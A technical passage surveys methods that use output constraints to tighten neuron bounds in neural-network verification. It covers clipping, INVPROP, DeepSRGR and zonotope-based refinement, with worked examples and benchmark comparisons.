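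It stores the linear bounds from an earlier calculation. Suppose vᵀx + w is a stored lower bound on a hidden neuron, and mᵀx + q ≤ 0 is a half-space that the output constraint imposes on the input. With a single multiplier β ≥ 0, a new lower bound on the neuron is

min over the input box of (v + βm)ᵀx + w + βq.

This bound is a piecewise linear function of β, with corners only where an entry of v + βm changes sign. The method sorts the values of β at these corners and finds the best β exactly, without gradient steps. For several half-spaces, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.0028 seconds per round on a graphics processor, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear-programming solver that they stopped after ten iterations. The two methods had similar accuracy.

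This is called complete clipping. Relaxed clipping is a faster variant that uses the half-spaces to shrink the input box and then concretises all the stored bounds over the new box. In one example, this took 0.3 seconds per case, while propagating the bounds again took 10 seconds. Relaxed clipping doesn't improve the bounds on the diagonal strip because the half-spaces don't shrink the box there. Complete clipping gives z1 ≥ −1.2, the same bound as INVPROP's first sweep. To tighten it further, the verifier has to recompute the lines that bound the ReLUs, which INVPROP does in every sweep.

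Zhou and colleagues do not compare their method with INVPROP, and most of their tests are ordinary forward problems. Their hardest control problems are closer to the inverse case. In these, the verifier must prove that a controller is stable for all states in a large box where a function measuring how far the system is from its target stays below a given level. The function's value should fall at every step. For a two-dimensional quadrotor, the verifier without clipping did not finish within three days. It took 209,504 seconds (about 58 hours) with relaxed clipping and 78,818 seconds (about 22 hours) with complete clipping. On a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished in time.

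However, tighter hidden bounds do not always save time. On nn4sys, a benchmark from the annual verification competition, complete clipping halved the number of cases but raised the total time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Relaxed clipping reduced the total time to 1,194 seconds.

Shmuel and Katz extend INVPROP's theorem to any activation function with linear upper and lower bounds, and to input regions other than boxes. They also let the multiplier γ apply to constraints on hidden neurons as well as on the output. The verifier can therefore find a joint constraint on several neurons and use it to compute the next one.

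They obtain the joint constraints in their multi-neuron method this way. They fix a constraint's coefficients and tune the multipliers to find the tightest constant, repeating the calculation for every combination of active and inactive states of the chosen neurons. The weakest of these constants is valid for every input, because each input puts the neurons in one of these combinations. The number of coefficient patterns grows from 4 for two neurons to 20 for three and 72 for four, so they choose only two or three neurons at a time. Their experiments cover robustness problems, and how much the joint constraints would tighten a preimage remains an open question.

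Other recent work approximates preimages without tuning every hidden bound against the output constraint. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) appends the output conditions to the network as a linear layer and gets its half-spaces from linear bounds on that layer, as PREMAP does. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* gives up certainty to handle larger problems. Its method, RF-ProVe, uses randomised decision trees to propose input regions that satisfy the output condition, then refines them by drawing new samples. It gives statistical guarantees on how much of each region satisfies the condition and how much of the preimage the regions cover. The regions may therefore miss part of the preimage and include a few inputs that violate the condition, which is a serious limitation for collision avoidance.

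## The hidden output constraint in ordinary robustness verification

Robustness verification tries to prove that f(x) > 0 for every input x in a region, where f(x) is a single number, such as the score of the correct class minus that of a rival. The problem explicitly restricts only the input, but it also implies an output constraint, because the proof only has to rule out inputs with f(x) ≤ 0. Forward bounds also cover all the inputs for which the property clearly holds, which makes them wider than the proof needs. The verifier can instead treat f(x) ≤ 0 as an output constraint and try to show that its preimage in the region is empty.

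### Assuming a counterexample

Suppose we want to prove that d > −0.25 on the small network for all x in [−2, 2]. This is true, since d is never negative, but even the best slopes only give d ≥ −0.5.

Now assume that some input x is a counterexample, so d ≤ −0.25. CROWN's lower bound on d is 0.5x, so 0.5x ≤ −0.25 and x ≤ −0.5. On [−2, −0.5] the first neuron is inactive, so d = ReLU(z2), which is never negative. This contradicts the assumption, so the property holds. The same steps work for any threshold below 0.

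The argument is a proof by contradiction. A counterexample would lie in the input region and satisfy f(x) ≤ 0, so every bound derived from these two conditions would hold for it. If the bounds contradict each other, no counterexample exists. If they don't, the result is inconclusive, because the relaxation may still contain behaviours that the network cannot produce.

Kotha and colleagues write the problem as minimising f(x) over the inputs in the region with f(x) ≤ 0. If there are any such inputs, the minimum is at most 0. If there are none, it is +∞ by convention. Any positive lower bound therefore proves the property. (One sentence in their paper prints the assumption as f(x) ≥ 0, but this would keep the safe inputs and discard the counterexamples.)

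Like INVPROP's bounds, the new bounds hold only under the assumed condition, so a verifier can't reuse them for a different property.

This matters for classifiers because a counterexample needs only one rival class to win. With ten classes, the condition is "rival 1 wins, or rival 2 wins", and so on up to rival 9. A linear program can't express this "or" directly, so the verifier has to bound the neurons separately for each rival that the forward bounds haven't already ruled out.

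### Linear programs over the possible counterexamples

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, built this idea into a tool called DeepSRGR. It starts with DeepPoly's bounds. For each remaining rival, it assumes the rival scores at least as high as the correct class and adds this condition to a linear program over the triangle relaxations. It then minimises and maximises every input and every unstable neuron. This gives a smaller input box and tighter neuron bounds, and DeepSRGR runs DeepPoly again with them. It repeats these steps until the constraints contradict each other or it reaches a limit, which was five rounds in the experiments.

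In one of their examples, two inputs x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], and the outputs are ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2.5). The aim is to prove that the second output is always larger. DeepPoly bounds the second output minus the first from below by 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 + 1.5, which can be as low as −0.5, so this bound doesn't prove the property. At any counterexample the expression is at most 0, which requires x1 ≤ 0 and x2 ≤ −2/3. These limits shrink the range of x1 − x2 from [−2, 2] to [−1/3, 1], and a second run of DeepPoly then gives a lower bound of 0.25, which proves the property.

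DeepSRGR can also strengthen its assumption from an inequality to an equality. The network's output changes continuously, so if a counterexample exists, the correct class must tie with a rival for the highest score somewhere between the original image and the counterexample. Once DeepSRGR has ruled out one rival, it can also assume that this rival scores below the correct class while it examines the others.

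More rounds do not always help, because a smaller interval can produce a looser relaxation at some points. DeepPoly's lower line for a ReLU has slope 1 on [−2, 3] but slope 0 on [−2, 1], so at z = 1 the relaxation on the smaller interval allows an output of 0, which the one on the larger interval excludes. Yang and colleagues show that the rounds may alternate between a finite number of limits instead of converging to one.

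The DeepSRGR experiments used 50 images on each of four MNIST networks. DeepPoly alone verified 14, 19, 14 and 25 of them, and DeepSRGR verified 35, 31, 25 and 36. But the linear programs made DeepSRGR slow, with average times per image ranging from 13 minutes on the smallest network to two and a half hours on the largest, where one image took 17 hours. Most of the benefit came in the early rounds. For the 15 images still unverified on the smallest network, raising the limit to 20 rounds verified two more, and raising it to 50 verified no others.

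Even an unfinished proof can be useful, because the remaining box over-approximates the preimage of the wrong answers. Its volume therefore gives an upper bound on the share of inputs that the network misclassifies. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks, this bound was less than a tenth of DeepPoly's in more than 75% of cases.

### The same assumption without a solver

INVPROP can use the assumption f(x) ≤ 0 through its multiplier γ, without solving linear programs. Kotha and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with and without INVPROP on Yang and colleagues' MNIST problems. α,β-CROWN combines tuned linear bounds with branch and bound. They tightened the bounds of all hidden layers and allowed five minutes per image. The table gives the number of images verified out of 50 and the average time in seconds.

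| Hidden layers × neurons | DeepSRGR | Time | α,β-CROWN | Time | With INVPROP | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 × 100 | 35 | 781 | 45 | 7.4 | 45 | 6.4 |
| 6 × 100 | 31 | 1,689 | 38 | 6.7 | 39 | 8.7 |
| 6 × 200 | 31 or 25 | 6,178 | 29 | 5.4 | 30 | 1.0 |
| 9 × 200 | 36 | 8,960 | 37 | 3.2 | 40 | 1.9 |

INVPROP verified only five more images in total, 154 instead of 149. It had a larger effect on time, cutting the average by more than 80% on the 6 × 200 network.

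On the 6 × 100 network, the average rose from 6.7 to 8.7 seconds. The averages appear to leave out images that reached the time limit. If so, the total times were about 255 and 339 seconds, and the one extra image that INVPROP verified could account for the whole difference.

The 6 × 200 network is also the only one where DeepSRGR may have verified more images than INVPROP. Kotha and colleagues' table gives 31 for DeepSRGR, but the preprint by Yang and colleagues gives 25. The figure may have changed in the published version, or 31 may have been copied by mistake from the row above. If 25 is correct, INVPROP verified more images on all four networks.

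A second test used YOLO, an object detector with 167,000 neurons and 8,112 inputs. α,β-CROWN could verify 348 of the 464 problems within seconds without tightening any hidden bounds, so Kotha and colleagues compared it with and without INVPROP on the other 116. The original version solved 48 within five minutes each. With INVPROP applied to the last two hidden layers, it solved six more and was faster on almost all the problems. More than half of the 116 remained unsolved.

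### Clipping in every branch

Clip-and-Verify, the method of Zhou and colleagues, avoids repeating INVPROP's gradient steps in every subproblem of branch and bound by reusing stored linear bounds. When it splits the input region, each round has four steps:

1. Compute a linear lower bound mᵀx + q on f over the current box. If its minimum is positive, this box needs no further work.
2. Otherwise, keep the half-space mᵀx + q ≤ 0, which contains every counterexample in the box.
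3. Split the box in two and use the half-space to shrink each part. This is relaxed clipping.
4. Bound the network again over each part, using the half-space to tighten the unstable neurons directly. This is complete clipping.

The third step isolates one input at a time, as the reverse interval step does with neurons, but uses a linear bound on the whole network instead of on a single layer. For one half-space, it gives the smallest box around the remaining points. If the box becomes empty, the original box contains no counterexample.

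Clipping after the split removes more than clipping before it. Suppose a and b lie in [−1, 1] and the half-space is a + b ≤ −0.5. Over the whole square, this constraint only gives a ≤ 0.5 and b ≤ 0.5. In the half where a ≥ 0, the same constraint gives b ≤ −0.5. On the competition benchmark lsnc, clipping after the split instead of before it reduced the number of subproblems from 92 million to 66 million.

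A verifier can also split on the sign of a neuron's pre-activation, which adds a different kind of constraint. In the branch where the pre-activation is at most 0, its linear lower bound must also be at most 0, which restricts the input to a half-space. In the branch where the pre-activation is at least 0, its linear upper bound must also be at least 0, which again restricts the input to a half-space.

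We can see the effect by proving d > −0.25 with a split on z2. If the verifier keeps the original bounds [−2, 2] for z1, the best lower bound on d is −0.5 in both branches, so it has to split again. With clipping, the branch z2 ≤ 0 gives x ≤ −1, so the first neuron is also inactive and d = 0. The branch z2 ≥ 0 gives x ≥ −1, so z1 lies in [−1, 2] and its upper line becomes 2(x + 1)/3. This gives d ≥ (x + 1)/3 ≥ 0. Both branches now satisfy d > −0.25, so the verifier doesn't need to split again.

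In a large network, Zhou and colleagues apply complete clipping only to the neurons whose relaxations seem to loosen the output bound most. The other neurons still benefit from the smaller input box. This raised the number of verified problems from 119 to 126 on the CIFAR-100 image benchmark and from 135 to 140 on TinyImageNet. Combined with a method that derives extra constraints from finished branches, it verified 131 and 144. These gains come from the sign constraints of the splits, so they show the value of refreshing hidden bounds but do not measure the value of assuming f(x) ≤ 0.

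### Carrying the constraint through a zonotope

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, transfer the output condition to the input without back-substitution. They describe sets as zonotopes, in which every point is a fixed centre plus a linear combination of factors that each range over [−1, 1]. For the small network, the input is x = 2ξ₁. Linear layers only change the centre and the coefficients. At an unstable ReLU, the method encloses the function between two parallel lines and adds a new factor for the position between them. This gives

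d = 0.625 + 0.5ξ₁ − 0.5ξ₂ + 0.375ξ₃,

where ξ₂ and ξ₃ belong to the two ReLUs. The input and the output share ξ₁, so a condition on d also restricts x. If d ≤ −0.25, then

0.5ξ₁ ≤ −0.875 + 0.5ξ₂ − 0.375ξ₃.

The right-hand side is at most 0, so ξ₁ ≤ 0 and x ≤ 0. Repeating the calculation over [−2, 0] gives x ≤ −1.5. Over [−2, −1.5] both neurons are inactive and d is 0, which completes the proof. This proof takes one more cut than the one with CROWN's lines because the parallel lines remove less of the interval here.

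With several inputs, the constraint cuts through the cube of possible factors at an angle, and finding the exact range of each factor requires two linear programs. Koller and colleagues instead isolate one factor at a time, as relaxed clipping does with inputs. On 45 aircraft collision-avoidance problems, their method averaged 1.0 second per problem, compared with 823.3 seconds for computing exact ranges. The average number of subproblems was almost the same, at 277.6 and 277.0 respectively. To save memory, the method stores only the ranges between branches, so it loses any slanted boundary, as other box methods do on the diagonal strip.

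The method also looks for real counterexamples by finding the factors that bring the enclosed output closest to violating the property and running the network on the corresponding input. Across eight benchmarks from the 2024 verification competition, shrinking the input set led to 13 more proofs and 155 more counterexamples. Shrinking probably makes the guessed inputs more accurate, because the smaller set still contains every counterexample. α,β-CROWN solved at least as many problems as this method on each benchmark, although it ran on more powerful hardware.

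### When the extra work pays

Both clipping and the zonotope method reduce the number of subproblems, but each subproblem takes longer. The table compares each verifier with and without its refinement. Figures for complete clipping are totals, and those for zonotopes are averages per problem, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Method and benchmark | Subproblems: without | With | Time (s): without | With |
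|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete clipping, lsnc | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115.3 | 84.3 |
| Complete clipping, aircraft | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 280.5 | 168.6 |
| Zonotopes, sentence classifier | 4,402 | 1,529 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Zonotopes, aircraft | 1,611 | 652 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Zonotopes, aircraft taxiing | 38.0 | 31.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Zonotopes, two-level lattice | 117.6 | 110.8 | 18.7 | 36.1 |

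On lsnc, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96% but the running time by only 27%, because each remaining subproblem took about 20 times as long. For the aircraft networks, relaxed clipping alone left more subproblems but finished sooner, in 150.3 seconds. The three benchmarks on which the zonotope refinement increased the average time have only two to five inputs. Koller and colleagues note that simple input splitting is already fast on two of them, and that the refinement removes few subproblems on the third. The extra work saves time when it prevents many further splits, as it did in the quadrotor problems that took days.

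The benefit also depends on how much the assumption excludes. If the forward bounds put f in [−1, 100], then f(x) ≤ 0 leaves only the lowest 1% of the interval, and the new constraint is likely to tighten the bounds on many neurons. If they put f in [−100, 1], the assumption excludes almost nothing. The method therefore works best on properties that the forward bounds nearly prove. DeepSRGR examines rivals in order of how close their lower bounds are to proving the property, starting with the closest.

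Having several output conditions helps when a counterexample must meet all of them, because each condition can exclude more inputs. Kotha and colleagues say this is why INVPROP suits the YOLO benchmark. When meeting any one condition is enough, as with the rival classes of an ordinary classifier, the verifier needs a separate set of hidden bounds for each condition, whereas one set of forward bounds works for all of them.

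INVPROP starts with the layers nearest the output, which the output constraint reaches through the fewest relaxations. In a deep network, the forward bounds of these layers have also accumulated the most error. Both points support tightening only the last two hidden layers for YOLO, but Kotha and colleagues don't compare this with other choices, so we don't know how much it would have helped to tighten earlier layers too.
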